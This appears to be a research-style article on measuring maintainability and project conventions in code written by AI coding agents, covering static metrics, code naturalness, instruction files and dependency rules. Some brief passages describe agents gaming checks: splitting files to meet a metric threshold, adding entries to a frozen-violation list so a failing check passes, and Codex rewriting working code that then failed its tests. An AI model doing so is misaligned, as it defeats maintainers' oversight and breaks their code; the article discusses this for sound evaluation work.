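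The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and argues that the maintainers' verdicts did not improve at all after early 2025. It predicts each model's acceptance rate from those of the other four. A flat line gives an average squared error of 0.0100, while METR's rising line gives 0.0129. But a flat line has an advantage with only five points because it requires estimating just one number, and failing to detect a trend in so little data is weak evidence that there was none.

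Readers who replied to *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the five models mix companies' flagships with smaller models, which could hide a trend. Acceptance rates can also stay flat while patches improve. With Claude Opus 4, patches that would otherwise have failed tests had only quality problems, but the maintainers still rejected them.

### First drafts, and what has changed since

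In METR's study, each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. The maintainers compared the models' first attempts with the human patches that projects had finally merged. METR does not present the gap it found as a limit on what the models can do, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

The reviews also differed from those in real projects, where automatic checks on each pull request, known as continuous integration, catch some faults before anyone reads the code. METR could not keep these checks running on old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers only that the patches had passed an automated grader. The issues were old, and the study covers only three projects and one way of running the agents.

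The models tested are also out of date, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's *Notes*, its running list of research updates, lists no repeat of the study on later models as of late November 2026. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects even large gaps to close quickly because AI capabilities double every few months.

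Test results can no longer distinguish much between strong models. On the leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, Claude Opus 5 solves 98% of the Verified tasks that take a person under 15 minutes and 97% of those that take 15 minutes to an hour. With scores this high, almost all the remaining differences between strong models would be in the problems that lead maintainers to reject patches.

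One common complaint is that patches change too much. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied 6,728 passing patches by 18 recent models on SWE-bench Verified. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, both of which METR had found missing in 2025.

The researchers checked whether the code was necessary by undoing one block of changes at a time and rerunning the tests. By this measure, 88.7% of the agents' code blocks were needed, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. But this measure relies on the tests, which don't cover everything the developers intended. When the researchers also counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the human patch did, the developers' share was 4.5 percentage points higher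 than the agents'. Neither measure covers naming, conventions or the reuse of existing functions.

Miguel de Icaza (2026) writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that over the past year AI fixes to his terminal library went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. He estimates that AI has a part in about 80% of its pull requests. His account covers one project, and the people who submit the patches have often chosen and corrected them first. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which describes a benchmark built on maintainers' criteria for merging, reports that even the most capable models of June 2026 struggled with it.

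## Static metrics of maintainability and what they predict

METR's maintainers had to read every patch they judged, which is slow and expensive. Static metrics are far cheaper because a tool computes them from the source text. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) cites a review that found almost 300 of them in papers from 2010 to 2015. A metric helps with overseeing coding agents only if a bad score means that later changes will take longer or go wrong more often. Nearly all tests of this so far have involved human programmers.

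### Five measures of one function

Suppose the bill-sharing application needs to show users how much they still owe. This function adds up one person's shares of the unpaid bills:

```python
def amount_owed(bills, person):
    owed = 0
    for bill in bills:
        if person in bill.people:
            if not bill.paid:
                owed += bill.share
    return owed
```

The simplest measure is length, which is seven lines here.

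Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For a single function, it equals one plus the number of decision points. `amount_owed` has one loop and two `if` statements, so its complexity is 4.

Halstead volume treats code as a string of symbols. The volume is N × log₂ n, where N is the total number of operators and operands and n is the number of different ones. Tools differ in what they count. If keywords and signs such as `=` are operators, names and numbers are operands, and brackets, commas and colons don't count, the function has 13 operators and 16 operands, so N is 29. Of these symbols, 18 are different, so the volume is 29 × log₂ 18, or about 121.

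The Maintainability Index combines these three numbers. Oman and Hagemeister introduced it in 1992 and set its constants using large projects at Hewlett-Packard. Their version also included the share of comments. Microsoft dropped the comments and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100, with V for Halstead volume, C for cyclomatic complexity and L for lines of code:

```
MI = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) × 100 / 171)
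```

For `amount_owed` this is (171 − 24.9 − 0.9 − 31.5) × 100 / 171, or about 66. Microsoft's tools mark any score of 20 or more as green.

Length has a much larger effect on this formula than branching. Doubling the number of lines lowers the index by 16.2 × ln 2, or 11.2 points before rescaling, while one more branch lowers it by 0.23. It would take about 49 extra branches to match the effect of doubling the length. Longer code usually has a higher Halstead volume too, which lowers the index further.

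Cognitive complexity is a newer measure meant to reflect how hard code is to follow. Each break in the straight-line flow adds one point, plus another for every level of nesting around it. The loop in `amount_owed` adds 1, the first `if` adds 2 and the second adds 3, for a total of 6.

A programmer could merge the two conditions into one line, `if person in bill.people and not bill.paid:`, without changing what the function does.

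| Measure | Nested version | Merged version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 7 | 6 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 3, or 4 if the tool counts `and` |
| Halstead volume | 121 | 123 |
| Maintainability Index | 66 | 68 |
| Cognitive complexity | 6 | 4 |

Only cognitive complexity changes much. Halstead volume rises slightly because `and` is a new symbol. If the programmer renamed the function to `do_stuff` and gave every variable a different single letter, none of the five values would change in either version, though the code would be much harder to read.

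Tools usually measure duplication as the share of lines that also appear elsewhere. If six screens each had their own copy of `amount_owed`, all 42 lines would count as duplicated, provided the tool's minimum match length was seven lines or fewer.

### Coupling and cohesion

Other metrics describe how the parts of a program depend on each other. The best known are the six that Chidamber and Kemerer proposed in the 1990s for classes. A class's functions are its methods, and it can inherit data and methods from a parent class. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, define the six roughly as follows:

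- weighted methods per class: the number of methods, which El Emam and colleagues weight by cyclomatic complexity
- coupling between objects: the number of other classes that this class uses or that use it
- response for a class: the number of its methods plus the methods that they call directly
- lack of cohesion in methods: the number of pairs of methods that share no data, minus the number of pairs that do, or zero if the result is negative
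- depth of inheritance tree: the number of levels from the class up to the top of its family of parent classes
- number of children: the number of classes that inherit from it

Cohesion is how well the contents of a class belong together. Suppose a `Bill` class has three methods. `split` uses the total and the list of people, `add_tip` uses the total, and `send_receipt` uses only an email address. Lack of cohesion is the number of method pairs that don't share data minus the number that do, which here is 2 − 1 = 1. Moving `send_receipt` to another class would reduce it to zero. That might be an improvement, but the formula only counts shared data, so it would give the same result if the three methods had nothing to do with bills.

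Several later cohesion metrics are variants of this one. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026) warns that agreement among such similar formulas can give the false impression that they all measure the same real property.

### How SonarQube and CodeScene produce a grade

Companies usually want one score for each file. SonarQube, a widely used static analysis tool, calculates one by adding up the estimated time to fix each rule violation in the file and dividing the sum by the estimated time to write the file, at 0.06 working days (about half an hour) per line. A result of up to 5% gets an A, up to 10% a B, up to 20% a C, up to 50% a D, and anything higher an E.

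Because SonarQube divides the estimated repair time by the estimated writing time, small files can get very bad grades. Borg and colleagues show a five-line Java class with three violations, two for how it declares a field and one for an empty constructor (the code that sets up a new object). SonarQube estimates that repairs would take 35 minutes, which is 23% of the estimated writing time, and gives the file a D. In a 500-line file, the same three violations would come to about 0.2%, and the file would keep its A.

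CodeScene scores a file's Code Health from 1 to 10, lowering the score for the code smells it finds. Code smells are patterns that suggest a poor design without proving one, such as a class that does too much or copied code. The tool checks for 25 of them in Java. It classes files that score 9 or more as "healthy" and those that score below 4 as "alert".

Much of the published evidence for Code Health comes from CodeScene, the company behind the metric. Tornhill founded the company and is the metric's main developer, Borg leads the company's research, and Ezzouhri was an intern there, as they declare in their paper. In their earlier studies of commercial code, alert files had 15 times as many defects as healthy files, and changes to alert files took 124% more time. These ratios alone don't show whether code smells caused the differences or the alert files were simply longer.

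Borg and colleagues also compete with SonarQube, which they criticise. But they cite similar criticism from a separate group. Lenarduzzi and colleagues found that the number of violations in a file did not correlate with the time developers took to fix issues, and that SonarQube generally overestimated repair times.

### The size confound

Longer code tends to contain more bugs and takes longer to read. It also tends to have more branches, methods and connections to other code. A metric that counts these can therefore predict bugs simply because it rises with length, in which case a line count would predict them just as well.

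El Emam and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on 220 classes. The share of classes with a fault looks very different for high and low coupling until one separates large classes from small ones:

| | Faulty, among highly coupled classes | Faulty, among loosely coupled classes |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |
| Large classes | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
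| Small classes | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |

Within each size group, coupling makes no difference to how often classes are faulty. Highly coupled classes are faulty more often overall because most of them are large, and large classes are usually faulty.

They then looked for the same effect in real data from 174 C++ classes in a telecommunications framework. Users had reported failures that were traced to faults in 70 of these classes. The table shows the factor by which the odds of a fault change when a metric rises by one standard deviation, so 1.00 means no change.

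| Metric | Correlation with lines of code | Odds multiplied by, ignoring size | Odds multiplied by, adjusting for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Response for a class | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Coupling between objects | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion in methods | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

Each of the four metrics had a statistically significant association with faults before the adjustment, as earlier studies had found for most of them, but none did afterward. Depth of inheritance had no association even before the adjustment, and too few classes had children to test the sixth metric. A journal version followed in 2001, and later researchers have cited it as a standard warning.

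With only 174 classes, a non-significant result does not prove that the effect is zero. The first two metrics follow length so closely that few classes differ in one but not the other, which makes the regression's estimates for these metrics imprecise. The result for coupling is stronger evidence, because coupling correlates only moderately with size and its effect still almost vanished.

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected to adjusting for class size. A confounder has to come causally before the variable it distorts, but developers can measure many design metrics before they can measure the length of the code. If a class grows long because its design gives it too many jobs, the bad design does some of its harm through length, and adjusting for length hides part of that harm. This is a good objection to the conclusion that design doesn't matter,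 but someone choosing a tool still needs to know whether the metric predicts anything that a line count doesn't.

Gil and Lalouche (2017) drew the most sweeping negative conclusion. According to *Revisiting the debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022), the pair studied code at the level of files and concluded that size is the only valid metric, because every other metric's correlation with size could explain its link to maintenance. In related doctoral work, Lalouche (2017) used a statistical method that condenses many overlapping metrics into a few independent components. Only the component that represented size was consistent from one project to another, or even between versions of the same project.

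A metric divided by the number of lines still depends on length. Cyclomatic complexity starts at 1 even for a function with no branches, so the divided score of a branchless function falls as the function gets longer, from 33 per hundred lines at three lines to about 3 at thirty. Chowdhury and colleagues found that every metric they divided in this way still correlated with size. The better method is to put length and the metric into one regression and check whether the metric improves the prediction over length alone.

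One study examined the histories of about 730,000 Java methods from 47 open-source projects and counted how often and how much each method changed in its first two years. It tested seven metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and the Maintainability Index, and concluded that such metrics help to predict changes even after allowing for size. How useful a metric was depended on the setting. For example, nesting depth worked better for short methods than for long ones because it varies less among long methods.

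The two studies may differ partly because they measured different units of code. Chowdhury and colleagues cite earlier evidence that cyclomatic complexity correlates strongly with size in large pieces of code but much less strongly in single methods. *Evaluation of Software Product Quality Metrics* (2020) likewise found most of the strong correlations between metrics in the largest quarter of classes. It also found that a few metrics, including depth of inheritance, did not correlate with length at all.

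How often a method changes is also an imperfect measure of how much effort it takes to maintain. *On the diffuseness and the impact on maintainability of code smells* points out that a class may change often because it has a central role in the program. That role may also be why the class has many smells. With 730,000 methods, even an effect too small to be useful would be statistically significant. Another 2022 study, *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java*, notes that researchers who defend other metrics also accept that size is the most important one.

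### Code smells and working time

Few studies have timed professional programmers as they changed real code. The most thorough is *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, 2013). Four companies had each built a web-based information system in Java to the same requirements. After two years of use, all four systems had to be adapted to changes in the underlying platform. The researchers hired six developers, chosen from a pool of 65 by their results on an earlier test of programming skill. Each developer spent three to four weeks doing the same three tasks on two of the systems, while a plug-in recorded the time they spent on each file.

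Before this work began, tools had searched the files for 12 code smells. They included:

- Feature Envy, a method that uses another class's data more than its own
- God Class, a class with too many responsibilities
- Shotgun Surgery, where one change requires small edits in many places, as with the six pasted copies of the bill-splitting code
- Refused Bequest, a class that doesn't want everything it inherits

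Sjøberg and colleagues then fitted a series of regressions to see what explained the time spent on each file.

| Factors in the regression | Variation in time explained |
|---|---|
| Developer, system, and first or second round | 15% |
| The same, plus the 12 smells | 36% |
| The same, plus the smells and file size | 42% |
| The same, plus the smells, file size and number of changes | 58% |
| The same, plus file size and number of changes but no smells | 58% |

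File size alone explained 38%, slightly more than all 12 smells together. In the fullest regression, no smell was significantly linked to extra time. Refused Bequest was linked to less time, but with 12 smells tested, one result of that strength could easily be due to chance.

An objection like Evanco's applies to the adjustment for the number of changes. If a smell causes trouble by making developers revise a file repeatedly, holding the number of revisions constant removes the effect under study. With an adjustment for file size only, files with Feature Envy did take longer, but this result also would not stay statistically significant after a correction for testing 12 smells. The systems contained only 11 God Classes, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

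The study also attributed time to the file where a developer spent it, so it could miss the effect of a smell such as Shotgun Surgery, which causes problems in other files. It covered the first major changes to four small systems, and smells may matter more after years of additions.

Research on copied code is just as mixed. One earlier study summarised by Sjøberg and colleagues found that only 36% of duplicated code in two Java projects needed the same changes in each copy. Another found more faults than average where programmers had changed some copies and not others in Java and C# systems, but not in a COBOL system. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies published mostly between 2010 and 2025, describes the effect of code smells on measured effort as inconsistent after adjusting for other factors. It found that smells in a program's overall design were more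 consistently linked to faults.

### Reading time and expert opinion

Much of the work of changing code is understanding it, so some researchers have tested whether metrics predict how easily people read code. Johnson and colleagues (2019) found that developers read code faster when it followed rules such as limited nesting. Chowdhury and colleagues looked at the published data and found that the snippets that broke the rules were much longer than those that followed them, which could by itself explain the difference in reading speed. Chowdhury and colleagues also list Scalabrino and colleagues (2017) among the studies that found existing metrics of little use for predicting how well people understand code.

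The evidence for cognitive complexity is more encouraging. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón et al., 2020) pooled about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets from earlier experiments with public data. Snippets with higher cognitive complexity tended to take longer to understand, and the metric also correlated with readers' own ratings. The paper calls it the first validated metric that is based only on code and reflects at least some aspects of understandability. It also warns that the experiments measured understanding in many different ways, and that nobody knows how these measures relate to each other. Longer snippets also take longer to read, so the correlation with time doesn't show how much the metric adds to a line count.

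Borg and colleagues compared several tools and a line count with expert opinion on 304 files from five open-source Java projects. At least three professionals had rated each file, and the majority considered 78% of the files maintainable. Each tool had to identify the other 22%.

The last column of the table gives the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen unmaintainable file below a randomly chosen maintainable one. Guessing would score 0.50. The trained model is a classifier that other researchers had built from 33 simple features of the same files.

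| Method | Flagged files that experts also found unmaintainable | Unmaintainable files flagged | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 83% | 81% | 0.97 |
| CodeScene Code Health below 9 | 89% | 77% | 0.95 |
| More than 275 lines | 87% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Microsoft Maintainability Index below 20 | 64% | 55% | 0.89 |
| SonarQube grade of B or worse | 11% | 12% | 0.60 |

Code Health did well with its standard threshold, whereas the 275-line limit came from earlier work on the same dataset. This gave the line count a small advantage in the first two columns, but not in the ranking score, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The Maintainability Index did worse than the line count, which is one of its components.

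SonarQube's grade did worse than flagging files at random, which would have been right about 22% of the time. The file it rated worst was small and had 31 violations, mostly of naming and ordering conventions, but the experts found it maintainable. Ranking files by SonarQube's total repair time, without dividing by length, raised SonarQube's score to 0.86.

Borg and colleagues emphasise that Code Health agreed with the majority more often than the average expert did, but the line count did too. Individual experts matched the consensus in only 70% of cases, so the result reflects disagreement among experts more than the skill of the tools. The ratings are also opinions, and experts may mark down a long file just for its length, so a tool that agrees with them has not necessarily found the code that takes the most effort to change. Code Health does have the advantage of naming the smells it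 found, while a line count identifies nothing to fix except the length.

### Using metrics without relying on them

Metrics are most useful at the extremes. Cook (2020), in *software metric outliers*, recalls running a complexity tool over his team's code and finding one function 100 times as complex as anything else, a problem he had been unaware of or had underestimated. He would not draw conclusions from a difference of 50%. A very high value may have an innocent cause, such as another program having generated the code, but checking takes little effort. Cook thinks code review is far better than any metric, and uses metrics to suggest what people should review first.

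Teams can also use metrics to track one codebase over time, which is safer than comparing it with others. *When do Software Complexity Metrics Mean Nothing?* (2016) found that the values typical of one project are a poor guide to those of another. A team that sees its average cognitive complexity double in a month has reason to investigate. It should look at code length alongside the metric, because scores often rise as a project grows. Lalouche found that most components were unstable even between versions of one project, which is a reason to follow a few simple counts rather than an elaborate combination.

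Making the number a target is riskier. Aranda and Wilson say in *Software Engineering*, an exchange of letters with Pierce, that a high line count is a symptom of complexity and that reducing it is not an appropriate goal in itself. Two of the systems that Sjøberg and colleagues studied each had between 10,000 and 11,500 lines, but one was divided into 58 files and the other into 127. The system with fewer, longer files took about 17 hours to maintain and the other about 28, after an adjustment for developers' practice. Two systems can't establish a general rule, but they show that splitting up long files doesn't necessarily save work. An agent rewarded for staying under a threshold could easily split files just to meet it.

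These metrics are of little use for judging a single patch. Fixes as small as those in METR's main study would barely change the score of a large file. The stdlib-js patch that ignored an existing function and added its own helper could have scored well on every measure described here. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) notes that these metrics cover only source code, so they miss program logic that developers write as instructions to a language model. The classic metrics also mostly failed to explain which attempts went wrong in experiments where agents had to build on earlier code.

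## Measuring whether code follows a project's conventions

To judge whether a name suits its project, a reviewer has to compare it with the rest of the code. A static metric cannot show this. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) found that about a third of the code reviews it examined contained comments on conventions, and almost a quarter suggested changes to names.

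Conventions come in three layers, and a program can check some far better than others.

Formatting covers spacing, indentation and line breaks. A formatter such as Black, for Python, rewrites any file in one fixed layout, and an automated check can confirm that a file follows that layout by testing whether the formatter would change it. Once a project has chosen a formatter and its settings, reviewers don't need to make decisions about formatting.

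Names and common idioms are harder to check. Allamanis and colleagues describe a Microsoft developer who named two parameters `res` and `str`, then changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings` after a reviewer objected. No linter rule lists those names, but a large codebase contains many similar ones, so a program can identify the usual names by counting.

A project's unwritten conventions include which helper function to call and how to report errors. For example, tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units that language models process, has a function that catches an error caused by certain characters, repairs the text and tries again. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash add a way to encode long texts in pieces. The new code passed all 18 functional checks for the task but left out the repair.

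### Scoring code by its average surprise

The statistical approach comes from *On the Naturalness of Software*, in which Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) proposed that most real code is repetitive and predictable, much like everyday language. It has four steps:

1. Split the project's code into tokens, such as names, keywords, operators and brackets.
2. Count how often each token follows each pair of preceding tokens.
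3. Turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Score new code by the average surprise of its tokens.

The surprise of a token with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A certain token has a surprise of 0, a token with an even chance has 1, and each further halving of the probability adds 1. The average is called cross-entropy:

```
H = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₂ aᵢ₋₁)
```

Here n is the number of tokens, and the probability of each token aᵢ depends on the two before it.

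Suppose a patch to the bill-sharing application must handle a group of zero people. After `if people == 0:`, it could `raise ValueError` or `return None`. The counts below are invented and exclude line breaks and indentation.

| Token | Previous two tokens | Share of cases in the project | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| `raise` | `0` `:` | 8 of 16 | 1 bit |
| `ValueError` | `:` `raise` | 20 of 40 | 1 bit |
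| `return` | `0` `:` | 1 of 16 | 4 bits |
| `None` | `:` `return` | 15 of 60 | 2 bits |

Raising the exception averages 1 bit per token and returning `None` averages 3, so raising the exception is closer to the project's usual style. A token that had never followed the preceding two tokens would have zero probability and infinite surprise. Models used in practice avoid this through smoothing, which reserves a little probability for unseen combinations.

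Hindle and colleagues tested such models on ten Java projects, training on 90% of each project's code and scoring the other 10%. English texts scored just under 8 bits per word at best, which is about as uncertain as a choice among 250 equally likely words. Some of the Java code scored below 2 bits per token, or fewer than four equally likely tokens.

To test whether Java's much simpler grammar explains the whole difference from English, the researchers trained a model on each project and used it to score the other nine. Every project was more predictable from its own code than from any other project's, so part of the regularity is specific to each project. Some of that is only vocabulary, since a billing program contains the name `bill` far more often than a search engine does.

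Predictability also varies within a project. *On the “naturalness” of buggy code* (2016) describes a refinement by Tu and colleagues that combines general counts with counts from nearby code. It gives the nearby counts more weight when the preceding tokens appear often in the nearby code.

Allamanis and colleagues used surprise to suggest better names. For a variable such as `res`, their tool Naturalize finds other names that appear in the same surroundings elsewhere in the project. It substitutes each one and suggests a change only if the score improves enough. The researchers altered names in existing code and checked whether the tool would restore the originals, and its top suggestions were 94% accurate. They also sent 18 patches based on its suggestions to five open-source projects, which accepted 14.

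Surprise is also related to whether maintainers accept a contribution. *Will they like this?* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli, 2015) cites a survey in which reviewers on GitHub ranked conformity with the project's style among their top priorities. The paper then uses language models to compare contributions with each project's existing code, and finds that rejected contributions were significantly less similar to it than accepted ones. This doesn't show that the unusual style caused the rejections, because a newcomer who writes unfamiliar-looking code may also have misunderstood what the project needs.

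### Rare but right, common but wrong

In the bill-sharing application, a measure based on surprise would rate a sixth copy of the slow loop as better code than the two-line fix that uses `divmod`. The copy would get a very low surprise score because five files already contain the loop, while the fix would get a high one because nothing in the project uses `divmod` yet.

Naturalize addresses part of this problem. Before training, it replaces every name that occurs only once with a single "rare name" marker. The model can then learn where unusual names are common, and the tool leaves unusual names in those places unchanged. This works only when the surrounding code is unusual too, so it would not protect a better construction that appears in an ordinary place.

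Bad habits that are common in a project also look normal. If the whole application stored money as floating-point numbers, which cannot represent most amounts exactly, a patch that used whole cents would look unusual. Allamanis and colleagues call their tool "descriptive, not prescriptive". Its threshold for rejecting a patch comes from a sample of the project's existing code, on the assumption that this code is good.

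Averages can also hide a serious departure from convention. One token with a surprise of 10 bits adds only 0.05 bits to the average of a 200-token patch. Naturalize avoids this by rejecting a patch for its worst name or formatting choice. But no such score would catch the fault in the tiktoken patch, because code the agent left out has no tokens to score.

### Inferring unwritten practice

He, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to look for such practices directly. Their system, RepoNorm, reads a project's documentation and code and proposes norms, each with a scope and any conditions or exceptions. It then looks for counterexamples.

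In Jinja, a library that fills in templates for web pages, the system found that several filters (functions that transform a value) return a special "undefined" value when the input is empty. It first proposed this as a norm for every filter that reduces a list to one value. But `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list and `join` returns empty text, so the system narrowed the norm to filters that pick one item, such as `first` and `max`.

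The researchers gave the resulting norms to three inexpensive models working on 121 tasks from six Python projects. For norms on matters such as tests, documentation, changelogs and style, this raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's compliance from 33.8% to 49.2%. Its compliance with norms about how the program behaves hardly changed, since it already met about 96% of them.

DeepSeek's patches passed every test and met every applicable norm on 10 tasks with RepoNorm and on 4 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. About 14% of the norms in a checked sample were wrong, so a project that used RepoNorm's output without reviewing it would give agents some false rules.

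### What developers write in instruction files

Projects can also state their conventions in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, which agent software loads at the start of each session. For the bill-sharing application, the file might contain:

```markdown
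## Code style
- Store money as whole cents, never as floating-point numbers
- Raise ValueError for invalid input; do not return None

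## Workflow
- Run `pytest` before opening a pull request
```

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files and labelled a sample of 332 by hand. Testing appeared in 75.9% of the sample, implementation details such as code style in 70.8%, and architecture in 68.1%. Some entries record local practices that no general linter could cover. For example, one browser extension's file requires interface components to come from the project's design folder.

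Non-functional requirements, which concern how well software works rather than what it does, were much less common. Only 14.8% of the files covered security and 14.5% covered performance, though 44.6% had advice on maintenance. An agent that follows such a file will often have no written guidance on whether its code is fast or secure enough.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. Code conventions and quality were the most common subject of the rules, covered in 74.4% of projects with such files. That figure is rough, because a language model assigned the subjects and a human reviewer agreed with it only about half the time. The model also classified 74.0% of the instructions as giving no reason. Without a reason, an agent has more difficulty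 handling cases that the rule's writer did not foresee.

### Do the files change what agents write?

Early research mostly measured whether instruction files help agents pass tests. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found no significant gain with four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The files also typically raised costs by around 20%. But the agents did follow the instructions. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. A file can therefore help agents follow conventions even if it has no effect on test results.

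Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) measured compliance with conventions more directly in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*. They turned the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects into 823 rules that a program can check. For example, Django requires `assertIs` in tests of true-or-false values, and one agent's patch passed every test but broke this rule by using `assertTrue`. The rules differ greatly between projects. Django requires an issue number in commit messages (the notes that accompany saved changes), while Flask forbids one.

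Four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, attempted 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In one condition, the prompt included the documentation's address and an instruction to consult it. In the other, the rules were in a local file. The table shows the average share of applicable rules that the models followed when run with one of the two agent programs tested.

| Kind of rule | Documentation online | Rules in a local file |
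|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Tests and test style | 67.4% | 71.4% |
| Documentation | 62.7% | 61.1% |
| Commit messages and version control | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| Code quality | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Pull request descriptions and release notes | 36.4% | 51.6% |
| Disclosure and other rules on AI use | 15.3% | 26.6% |

Across both agent programs, the local file raised compliance by 8.75 percentage points on average and hardly affected test results. Part of the gain came from giving the model the rules at all, because agents tried to open the online documentation in only 28.9% of runs. The rules came from the latest documentation and the tasks from older versions of the projects, so some rules are probably newer than the code.

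The file made little difference to style, perhaps because agents already pick up style from training and from the code around them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how existing code influences two Claude and two GPT models in *Precedent or Intent?*. They asked each agent to add a function to a small task-management program and follow the existing conventions, without saying what those were. The choices included whether to return identifiers as numbers or text. Without examples, all four models preferred the same options. When all the existing code did the opposite, the models followed the code in 359 of 360 trials.

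Nearby code influenced the agents' style far more than code elsewhere in the codebase. When the files for tasks used one style and the similar files for projects used another, a new function for tasks matched the task files about 96% of the time. Agents that copy nearby code this closely will also copy its bad habits, and a model trained on the same codebase will not flag the result as unusual.

A written rule can lead coding agents to depart from the conventions in existing code. In four open-source projects, Zhu, Xu and colleagues added to the instruction file a rule that contradicted the existing code. The number of patches that both worked and followed the rule rose from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

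Following the instruction file causes problems when the file is out of date. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and the code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

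Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instruction file saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation. This raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The same sentence would presumably weaken a rule that a team wrote to replace a bad habit, so the team needs to say which of its rules describe the code and which are meant to change it.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) used scripts to check whether 6,541 commits by agents in 268 real repositories followed individual instructions. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often the agents would have done the same things without the instructions.

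Rewording or rearranging a configuration file may not be enough to make agents follow instructions they ignore. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the file's length, the position of the tested instruction, the number of files and whether another instruction contradicted the tested one. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), these experiments covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found no detectable effect of file structure.

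Turning a rule into a mechanical check seems to improve compliance. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a system that converts rules from AGENTS.md into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. But many conventions do not convert into exact checks. Dang and colleagues started with 1,759 rules and kept the 823 that were mandatory and that a program could check. Of the resulting checks, 64% only approximate the rule they enforce.

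## Checking the structure of a design by rule

Mechanical checks miss some failures of design coherence only because nobody has written the design down. Once someone has, a program can compare at least part of it with the code. The easiest part to check is which modules may depend on which others.

Suppose the developers of the bill-sharing application agree on three layers. Screens show bills and accept input, billing does the arithmetic, and storage saves and loads the data. Screens may call billing and billing may call storage, but screens must not call storage directly. This lets the developers replace the database without changing any screen. An agent asked to show last month's bills might still write a screen that reads directly from the database, and its patch could pass every test and type check.

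### Dependency rules

ArchUnit is a free library that checks rules like this in Java programs. It reads the compiled code, works out which classes use which others, and compares the result with rules that run as ordinary unit tests. If the bill-sharing application were written in Java, its rule could look like this:

```java
layeredArchitecture().consideringAllDependencies()
    .layer("Screens").definedBy("..screens..")
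    .layer("Billing").definedBy("..billing..")
    .layer("Storage").definedBy("..storage..")
    .whereLayer("Billing").mayOnlyBeAccessedByLayers("Screens")
    .whereLayer("Storage").mayOnlyBeAccessedByLayers("Billing");
```

The new screen fails this test, and the error message names the forbidden call. The library can also find circular dependencies and enforce naming rules. An example from devonfw, a set of development guidelines, requires class names in one part of a program to end in `Entity`. According to a Baeldung tutorial, a team can also "freeze" its existing violations so that the tests report only new ones. An old project can therefore adopt a rule without first fixing all the code that breaks it.

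If the check passes, no dependency visible in the compiled code breaks the rule, even in code that no test runs. But a screen that calculates tips itself also passes, because arithmetic in the wrong layer creates no forbidden dependency.

Rules can also be wrong. The Apache Flink project, which develops an open-source system for processing streams of data, tells contributors who trigger a new violation to check first whether the tool flagged their code correctly. If it did, they should try to rework the change; otherwise, they should open an issue so that someone can improve the rule. Contributors can also add a violation to the stored list by switching on a setting and rerunning the tests. A coding agent could do the same just to make a failing check pass, so maintainers who rely on frozen rules have to review changes to the list as well as the code.

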